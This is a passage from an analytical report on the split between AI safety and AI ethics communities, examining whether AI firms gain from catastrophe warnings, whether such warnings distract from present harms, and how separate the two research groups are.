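In July 2023 two journalists asked Bender about the apparent schism between AI safety and AI ethics. She objected to the question in *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (Bender, 2023). In a passage reproduced by OODA Loop, she argued that a schism is a break in "something that once was a whole", and that these groups had never been a single whole.

The two communities were largely separate, with different roots, meetings and funders, long before they began to argue. Some people did cross between them, including some winners of the Future of Life Institute's first grants, but those winners were taking part in a programme that others had designed.

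Bender also separated the two groups by describing one as making noise about "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" and the other as addressing "actual harms", and she did not treat their disagreement as a debate. If the two were never colleagues, critics have no duty to compromise with the safety side, and journalists have no reason to give it equal space. The history supports her claim that the groups began separately, but it does not show whether the fears are fantasies.

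Some people who called for peace between the two groups assumed that they belonged together. An essay from the Carnegie Council, an American organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, lamented that "natural allies" were fighting each other, and warned that the division helped vested interests to sideline ethics. Bender's objection casts doubt on whether the groups were natural allies, but groups can become allies without a common origin, as the campaign against nuclear tests had shown.

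## Does the AI industry gain from warnings of catastrophe?

Critics who called the May 2023 statement on extinction self-serving were making several accusations. A company that says its product could end the world advertises how powerful the product is. It may obtain rules that only large firms can afford to follow. It may keep regulators focused on the future instead of on what the company already owes people. And it can argue that, since someone will build the dangerous machine, a careful company should build it first. A company could gain any of these benefits without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

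Bristow and colleagues report that some people in AI ethics want safety researchers to admit that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. It is easy to accept that the companies benefit, but harder to establish how much, and whether the benefits explain their warnings.

### Advertising

Warnings of catastrophe may attract investors to AI companies, whereas predicting crashes would not help an airline fill seats. This is because the same abilities make an AI model dangerous and useful. A program that can break into a bank's computers can also find the security flaws that the bank needs to fix, so an investor who thinks extinction is unlikely may still take a warning about a model's power as good news.

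In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version, saying that people might use it to produce false or abusive text in bulk. The decision made headlines, and some researchers called it a stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The publicity was valuable, but a cautious laboratory still unsure what its model could do might have done the same.

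More recent warnings have raised similar doubts. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an appeal for legal limits on AI. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased models had found a new way to attack encryption standards (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). The disclosure supported Amodei's warning and also showed what the models could do. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was by then preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

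Amodei himself describes one commercial benefit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit came because of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then take more interest in the same practices. His account is evidence that a reputation for caution attracts staff, who are among the scarcest resources in AI.

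Only executives' private statements could prove that the warnings were meant as advertising, and those made public so far suggest they were not. Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that its founders told one another in 2017, when they had almost nothing to sell, that they feared an "AGI dictatorship". The warnings have also hurt the industry politically. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) describes lawmakers losing patience with AI leaders and treating them as a "monumental political liability".

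### Rules that only large firms can meet

Some costs of regulation are the same for every company. If testing and paperwork cost $5 million a year, a firm with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue on them, while a firm with revenue of $10 million spends 50%. Large firms have sometimes supported regulation that hurt their rivals. Philip Morris, the biggest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, and competitors nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

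People who suspect that AI companies gain from warnings of catastrophe often cite Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI models above some level of capability and could take the licence away. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such an agency. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to send recommendations. The exchange showed how easily a legislature without expertise may ask the industry to choose its own regulator.

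Altman told the senators that the burden should fall on companies like OpenAI and Google, and that the rules should not slow down small start-ups. A licence with a high threshold would spare small companies, though it could still hold back a well-funded newcomer trying to catch up. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead. Each company's preference suited its business, since OpenAI led in large models and IBM did not.

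But in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. If he had wanted licences to shut out competitors, he would have had more reason to want them by then, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown how cheaply a rival could approach OpenAI's results. His change of position on licences does not fit a long-term plan to capture the regulator, but it makes his original support for them look less firm.

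### The policy fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers across Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that placed fellows in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. Critics quoted in the report said this network was pushing lawmakers to focus on distant risks and to favour licensing, which could help leading companies. They also pointed to Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon denied promoting any agenda.

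Critics were right to object to the arrangement, because congressional offices have few technical staff and whoever pays for the expert influences which problems the office hears about. However, the report did not show a fellow changing a bill to suit a company, and Congress never passed a licensing law. That December, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were more directly involved, helping to pay for other AI fellows in Senate offices through a scientific association. Not all of those companies warn of extinction, so such warnings were not necessary to gain access.

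### SB 1047

A California bill, SB 1047, gave AI companies a chance to support binding rules on catastrophic risk. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with the backing of the Center for AI Safety's political arm. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire independent auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. If a violation did serious harm, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and more for later violations.

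A company that warned of catastrophe to win favourable rules should have liked much of the bill. Its threshold exempted nearly every start-up, and the bill did not deal with copyright, bias or wages. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) criticise the bill's "alarmist" framing and quote its aim of preventing harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". So in this case, legislators accepted the industry's own description of the danger.

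OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California and that the federal government should make such rules. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it now that it was being considered. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill.

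Anthropic objected to the first version of the bill. After the legislature made some of the changes Anthropic wanted, including narrowing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, Amodei wrote that the benefits "likely" outweighed the costs, though he was not certain. Musk, who by then owned an AI company, supported the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. The firm and many start-ups feared that liability would stop Meta from giving away models that smaller companies built on, so even small firms that the bill exempted had reason to oppose it.

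Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He did not claim that it favoured large firms.

The episode is strong evidence against the claim that the industry as a whole uses warnings of catastrophe to obtain regulation. Most of the big companies fought a bill on catastrophic risk that spared their small competitors. They did not all share the fear either. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had long ridiculed it. Bareis and colleagues argue that Andreessen's political connections have helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy, but his firm was among the best-known opponents of the bill that addressed this risk most seriously.

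OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 supports a different suspicion, that a company can easily call for regulation in general while opposing particular laws. Asking for a federal agency that Congress is unlikely to create carries little risk for a company and makes it look responsible. OpenAI may have had honest objections to the bill, and some people with no stake in the companies shared them. But after 2024, its general statements in favour of regulation counted for less as evidence of its views than its position on the next bill.

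### SB 53

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a much milder bill also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. It has no general audit requirement, creates no new liability for a catastrophe itself, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $10 million even for the cheapest model it covered.

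Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and asked the state to count companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European arrangements. Anthropic already published the kind of safety plans the law requires, so the law added little to its work while making less careful competitors do the same. Both a company seeking a competitive advantage and one that sincerely wanted higher standards across the industry would have supported it. The endorsement is therefore weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives than support for a law that demanded more of the company would have been.

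### Keeping regulators away from present liabilities

Bristow and colleagues quote a person who complains that conversations about "some unknown machine entity" destroying the world leave out underpaid people and stolen data. If companies encourage those conversations to protect themselves, we would expect them to ask for rules on future machines while resisting rules on current products.

OpenAI called for regulation and also lobbied to limit it. *Time* obtained documents showing that in 2022 the company lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" by default under the EU's AI Act. That category carries strict duties and covers uses such as hiring, credit and policing. In May 2023, eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he withdrew the remark within days. At that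 point OpenAI was far more receptive to a licensing scheme that had not yet been drafted than to a bill already before the European Parliament.

This is inconsistent, but OpenAI does not seem to have used the warnings to resist legal limits. In March 2025 it asked the American government to let developers train models on copyrighted work, arguing that China would otherwise win the race. It did not appeal to the danger of extinction. The warnings have not distracted judges from present problems either. Anthropic, the company most associated with warnings, agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for copying pirated books. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills, many of them about present problems such as faked sexual images.

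### A reason to build first

Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". He argues that a successful company can show that careful practices are possible, and that competition for staff and customers will then lead others to copy them. He says this is different from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits to "a real tension", because the strategy works best for the leading company, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

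Some of what he predicted has happened. After Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safety measures to what its models could do, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted comparable ones within eight months. His larger claim, that Anthropic's existence has reduced the total risk, cannot be checked directly because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic. Skeptics can point to the stronger models that competitors built to keep up.

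The belief that AI could cause a catastrophe can support the decision to build it, however dangerous it appears. If the danger is small, there is no reason to stop, and if it is great, it matters more that careful people lead. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and present human control as the reason both to keep building and to limit what they build.

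Still, the companies did not need this argument to build large models. Meta built them while its leading scientist mocked fears of catastrophe. The argument matters more for persuading people who would otherwise object, such as safety researchers deciding whether to work at a frontier lab. Those people now include many of the labs' own staff. VandeHei and Allen relay reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

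### What the labs asked for in 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which called for slower progress in AI and acknowledged that such advocacy gets Anthropic accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the end of the month the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

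A month after the essay, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the bill would override some state laws and let labs pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. SB 53 uses the same figures to define the risks a company must plan for, rather than to limit when the government can act.

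The angriest critics of Anthropic's draft bill came from the safety side. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and wrote that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its stated concerns. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put policies the company had advocated for months into legislative form, and that the ideas in Amodei's essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic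 promised revisions.

Amodei asks for considerably more in his November essay. He proposes five duties for developers of frontier models, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. All five could hurt a leading lab, though most could also help it.

| Proposed duty | Possible cost to a leading lab | Possible benefit to a leading lab |
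|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents | Delay and embarrassment | Newer frontier labs bear a similar cost on less revenue |
| Pass tests by agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a model | Loss of a finished product | Official approval to show customers |
| Admit evaluators with nearly the access of employees | Outsiders see mistakes and secrets | Public trust |
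| Wait before using a much stronger model to develop its successors | The lab with the strongest model has to wait first | Rivals face the same wait later |
| Keep to a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Slower growth | Competitors find it harder to overtake |

Along with these duties, Amodei wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on "distillation", in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. These measures may make the world safer, and they would also protect Anthropic's products from cheaper imitations. Wang argued in 2024 that talk of catastrophe and a cold war with China can serve commercial interests and close off debate about such trade-offs.

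Anthropic has begun to follow some of its own proposals, but less strictly. VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic itself waits 14 days. It also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Both voluntary steps are expensive for a company in a close race, but if Anthropic thinks 60 days are necessary for safety, its choice of 14 remains unexplained.

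OpenAI's proposal is harder to assess. Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Until someone settles those points, OpenAI gives up nothing by making the proposal. Altman and Brockman do say, however, that OpenAI's pause in training and testing that September came "at a real competitive cost".

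### One accusation, opposite remedies

David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that its duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for themselves. He is right about fixed costs, but how much they matter depends on which models a law covers. Amodei proposed the duties for frontier developers, and a threshold like California's would exempt a firm adapting a small model. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if Congress extended the duties to small models. Some safety advocates might want that, because people can download and alter those models with few safeguards.

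That September, Sacks also suggested that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, which had set off the new demands for regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that he wants to leave safety to the developers. This seems inconsistent with his accusation, because it entrusts the public's safety to the same companies he accuses of manipulating the public. Judging the arguments by motive would also count against Sacks, a venture capitalist who defends the kind of start-ups that venture capitalists invest in.

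Writers on the left share his suspicion but reach the opposite conclusion, that people outside the industry should write stricter rules because the industry is trying to write its own. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Karpf would take Amodei's warnings seriously only as a reason to stop trusting him with so much power.

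If a draft law favours large companies, Congress can drop it, or it can exempt small developers, have the government pay the evaluators and remove the clauses that protect the companies from state laws. Knowing whether the industry gains from warnings of catastrophe is not enough to decide which remedy is better, because that depends on how dangerous the models are and how competent the regulator would be. Both sides also have funding, including from rival political action committees.

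### Motive, truth and conflicts of interest

AI companies may gain from warnings of catastrophe, which is a good reason to seek a second opinion, but the gain doesn't show that the warnings are false or that the people giving them are lying. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Researchers with no company to protect, such as Yoshua Bengio, have given similar warnings and supported SB 1047, and their judgement is closer to an independent opinion.

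A sincere person can still have a conflict of interest. A judge who owns shares in a company must withdraw from its case even if everyone believes the judge is honest, because honest people also tend to find reasons for what benefits them. Altman testified to senators in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. That removed one temptation, but his position, reputation and considerable influence still depended on the company's success.

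Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His reason is that a single company could defect and endanger everyone. But self-regulation is also a problem at a company that never defects. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's leaders would have to reach that conclusion about their own product, on evidence they largely control, while preparing to sell shares in the company. Outside evaluators could reach it more freely if the company did not choose or pay them.

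## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Critics have argued since 2016, and most forcefully in 2023, that talk of catastrophe takes attention, money or regulation away from present-day harms. They still make this claim. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, calls the existential-risk thesis "an ideological distraction" from the concentration of computing power. The distraction need not be intentional. Reporters, donors and lawmakers have limited time and money, so a sincere warning about extinction could draw attention away from harms such as wrongful arrests as easily as a self-serving one.

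If warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, those harms would have received more attention had people talked less about catastrophe. Two common arguments don't show whether this is true. Critics cite the amount of attention that extinction receives, but that attention might otherwise have gone to subjects unrelated to AI. Defenders reply that attention to bias has grown too, but it might have grown faster without the warnings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which criticised Nature's editorial against doomsday talk, asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. People can care about both, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

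The claim has at least four versions. Warnings of catastrophe might make the public worry less about present harms, make journalists write less about them, take research money from the people who study them, or take up time that lawmakers would have spent on them. A finding on one version does not settle the others, since the public could, for example, keep worrying about bias while a foundation moved its grants elsewhere.

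### The case for distraction

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues make the fullest academic case that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms in *AI and the falling sky* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*, 2024). They argue that extinction makes headlines, so people give it more weight than its uncertain odds justify. The loudest warnings, they say, come from technology executives, who have money at stake, and from effective altruists, who are mostly young, white and Western. Neither group is well placed to notice harms to other people. For example, an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people lack internet access, generates none. An AI system trained on such data may serve Mozambicans badly, even if no one intends it.

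Longtermism can then make the neglect seem justified, because future people may vastly outnumber present ones. Jecker and colleagues note that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist philosopher, concedes that his view directs resources away from problems such as global poverty. They want people to weigh existential risk alongside AI's benefits, its present harms and other threats to humanity, rather than ignore it. They think it is inconsistent to halt AI for the sake of survival while doing little about nuclear weapons.

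Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it. This is a plausible account of why warnings of catastrophe might distract from present harms, but it does not measure whether they do or show which subjects lose attention. The main survey cited for the claim gives it little support. *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists in 2023, the year of the extinction statement, and 58% said that AI tools in science could entrench bias.

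In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the popular argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer those debates towards the future, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either premise. They argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, and that executives dominate policy debates in many industries where nobody talks about extinction. They concede some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may be a priority for someone worried about present systems but nearly useless to someone worried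 about future ones.

Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The paper's demand for evidence is fair regardless of who wrote it, but its own evidence on attention and funding comes largely from one source, discussed below, that has a stake in the debate.

### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first version directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

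In each study, one group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great the impact would be.

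If warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present harms, reading about extinction should lower their ratings of immediate harms, and the numbers in the last three rows below should be negative. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests.

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings of | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
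|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about AI's capacity for catastrophe. The only hint that they distracted people from present harms comes from Study 2, where the impact participants expected from immediate harms fell by 0.42 points. This fall narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051) and did not recur in Study 3. The figures published for Study 3 imply a range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points for the change, which makes a fall as large as Study 2's unlikely. However, Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it included no British people and its participants rated every statement, whereas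 those in Study 2 rated one of each kind.

In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means extinction. They may not have taken the catastrophic outcomes literally, or they may have read the top of the scale as "very bad".

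The experiments are good evidence of how a few headlines affect readers' opinions immediately afterwards, but weaker evidence of the effects of months of coverage. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of public warnings, so the people shown headlines about extinction had heard only a little more about it than the control group had. Ratings also let participants call every problem serious, so they don't directly measure distraction, which is about what people give up when they have to choose. And the participants were not the people who set the agendas of newspapers, foundations or legislatures.

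In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that talk about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further and said that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, concludes.

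### News and searches

The best figures on news coverage come from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used an OpenAI model to pick out 12,385 that reported harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. An article could count in several categories. Of the American articles, 37% mentioned social, economic or environmental harms, 31% misuse by malicious people, 20% discrimination or toxic content, and 20% failures and limitations of AI systems. The last category includes extinction, but also chatbots that break their own rules.

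Stories about machines escaping human control were therefore a minority of the coverage. The sample is incomplete, though, because the researchers could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified and had to leave out those behind paywalls. They also did not compare coverage before and after the letters of 2023, so they could not tell whether the letters drew coverage away from present harms. Headlines may give a different impression from the articles. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 that found they were often sensational and tended towards warnings.

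For trends over time, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a compilation that someone working in AI governance posted to an effective altruist forum in late 2023. The compiler, who disclosed being closer to the safety camp, used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk had affected interest in 14 other topics. The compiler concluded that interest in existential risk had not reduced interest in present harms, except possibly copyright.

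In the compiler's own data, however, interest in existential risk also went with slightly fewer searches for "AI ethics", and the margin of error for that estimate excludes zero. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell after the spring of 2023, although the text lists them among the topics that gained. The largest positive effect was on searches for Emily Bender, perhaps because journalists were quoting her replies to the letters. All the effects were modest, and the method assumes that no outside event, such as a copyright lawsuit, affected both sets of searches, which the compiler admits is false. The data rule out a collapse of interest in present harms but cannot show what caused the smaller changes.

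### Research money

The same compilation lists grants from two foundations that fund AI ethics. One of them, the Ford Foundation, gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three. Annual support therefore rose for both, and the League's rose to nearly four times its earlier level. But these are two of the best-known organisations in the field, the foundation may have made its decisions before the warnings peaked, and nobody knows what it would have given without them.

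Larger commitments followed, including the Humanity AI plan from ten foundations. The field's clearest loss came when the National Science Foundation cancelled grants, but fear of rogue AI did not cause those cancellations.

The effect of these warnings also depends on where the money for AI safety would have gone otherwise. Much of it comes from effective altruists, who also tend to support causes such as global health. If their fear of AI led them to divert money from anyone, it was probably from poor people at risk of malaria, not researchers studying biased software. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan making this complaint: "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" That would still be a diversion from present suffering, but critics usually object that money is diverted from work on the present harms of AI. Their objection is more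 plausible for university departments and public research agencies, where proposals on both subjects may compete for the same posts and grants. No study has followed such a budget through 2023 to see which proposals were turned down.

### Lawmakers' time

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords said exaggerated fears about humanity's survival must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

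Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. For each of 24 risks, they counted how many documents mentioned it and how many of those documents described specific measures in some detail.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents that treat it in detail |
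|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Critics are right that officials have neglected the environment, jobs and corporate power. But officials have also written little about machines with their own goals, the fear that critics most often call a distraction. It appears in no more documents than environmental harm does, and in fewer than half as many as discrimination. Security is much more prominent, and governments have reasons to care about it that are unrelated to existential risk.

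Hung and colleagues counted proposals along with enacted laws and did not compare years, so the table cannot show whether attention to one subject reduced attention to another. An AI model classified the documents, and MIT, which runs the underlying project, warns that such models tend to overstate how much a document covers.

Enacted laws are a better guide to what lawmakers finished. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* lists 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private developers and users of AI, and one federal law, on intimate images published without consent. In 2025, California and New York each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models and another on companion chatbots. In the two states where bills on catastrophic risk were most likely to take up the time needed for bills on companion chatbots, both kinds passed.

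State legislation in 2026 seems at first to support the critics more. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed the leading law of this kind in 2024, but repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, 2026, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*). Meanwhile, in July, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law, modelled on California's and New York's (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

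Opinions differ on how much Colorado gave up. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as shifting focus from the technology to its results, while Brennen says the law is much narrower. In either case, Colorado did not replace its focus on discrimination with a focus on catastrophe. Lawmakers across the country mostly turned to other present harms. By 1 July, states had passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six restricting health insurers' use of AI.

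Brennen suspects that federal pressure influenced the choice of subjects. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge burdensome state AI laws, but said that rules on child safety should be left alone. Federal pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because the administration also opposed state laws on frontier AI. Another part may be that a broad discrimination law can affect every bank, landlord and employer that uses AI, so it has many more opponents than a law that applies to a handful of developers.

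### Does alarm help instead?

Some safety advocates claim that alarm about catastrophe raises interest in regulating AI of every kind, rather than distracting from present harms. Study 1 gives this a little support, since reading about extinction also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm. In Study 3, the effect was smaller and no longer significant. A student project on the same effective altruist forum, with only 82 respondents, found that people who first answered questions about AI safety were more willing to support policies against bias.

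The best political example comes from the European Parliament, where members published their own open letter after the pause letter. They doubted the pause letter's more alarming claims but agreed that AI needed political attention. The Parliament was already working on the AI Act, however, so their letter may have changed little.

People who want the public to press for stronger rules have found that alarming messages work less well than they hoped. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, whereas concern rises when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and communications groups that want more public engagement with AI risk, so their finding challenges an approach some of their allies have long used.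 If they are right, most people's fear of catastrophe is too weak to distract them from present harms or to win their support for laws against those harms.

### Where each version stands

The evidence supports none of the four versions of the claim. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments largely refute the version about public concern, at least as a quick effect on individual readers. The strong version about lawmakers is that fear of catastrophe stops them from acting on present harms. This is also wrong for the American states, which have kept passing laws on such harms. A weaker version, that without this fear lawmakers would have held more hearings on discrimination or written better laws, is untested.

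News coverage does not suggest that warnings of catastrophe have become dominant, but nobody has measured whether they displaced attention to present harms. The claim that they divert research money is also untested, although some grants have grown. A public agency's rejected grant applications, or a committee's calendar from before and after spring 2023, would be better evidence than another survey.

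## How separate are the two groups in their research and beliefs?

Two studies have measured how separate AI safety and AI ethics are, using public records of whom researchers work with and whose ideas they discuss. Surveys add some evidence about beliefs, though most of them covered AI researchers in general, not members of the two groups.

### Who writes papers together

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to discard papers that weren't about either subject, which left 6,442. They labeled papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the 9.5% that matched both as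 mixed. They labeled each author the same way, based on the keywords in all of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of authors who had written a paper together and measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose a small network has ten links. Five join two safety researchers, three join two ethics researchers, and two join one of each. Eight of the ten links are within a field, so homophily is 80%. Each group's own figure is lower because the two links between fields are included in both groups' totals. Five of the safety researchers' seven links are with each other (71%), and three of the ethics researchers' five links are with each other (60%).

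Whether 80% is high depends on the relative sizes of the two fields. Suppose people choose co-authors at random. If the fields are equally large, about half the links will stay within a field, but if 90% of the people are safety researchers, 82% will (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A homophily figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share expected by chance.

Roytburg and Miller found that among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same group. They compared the network with versions in which they had shuffled the authors' group labels and versions in which they had rewired the links at random, and chance could not explain the figure in either comparison.

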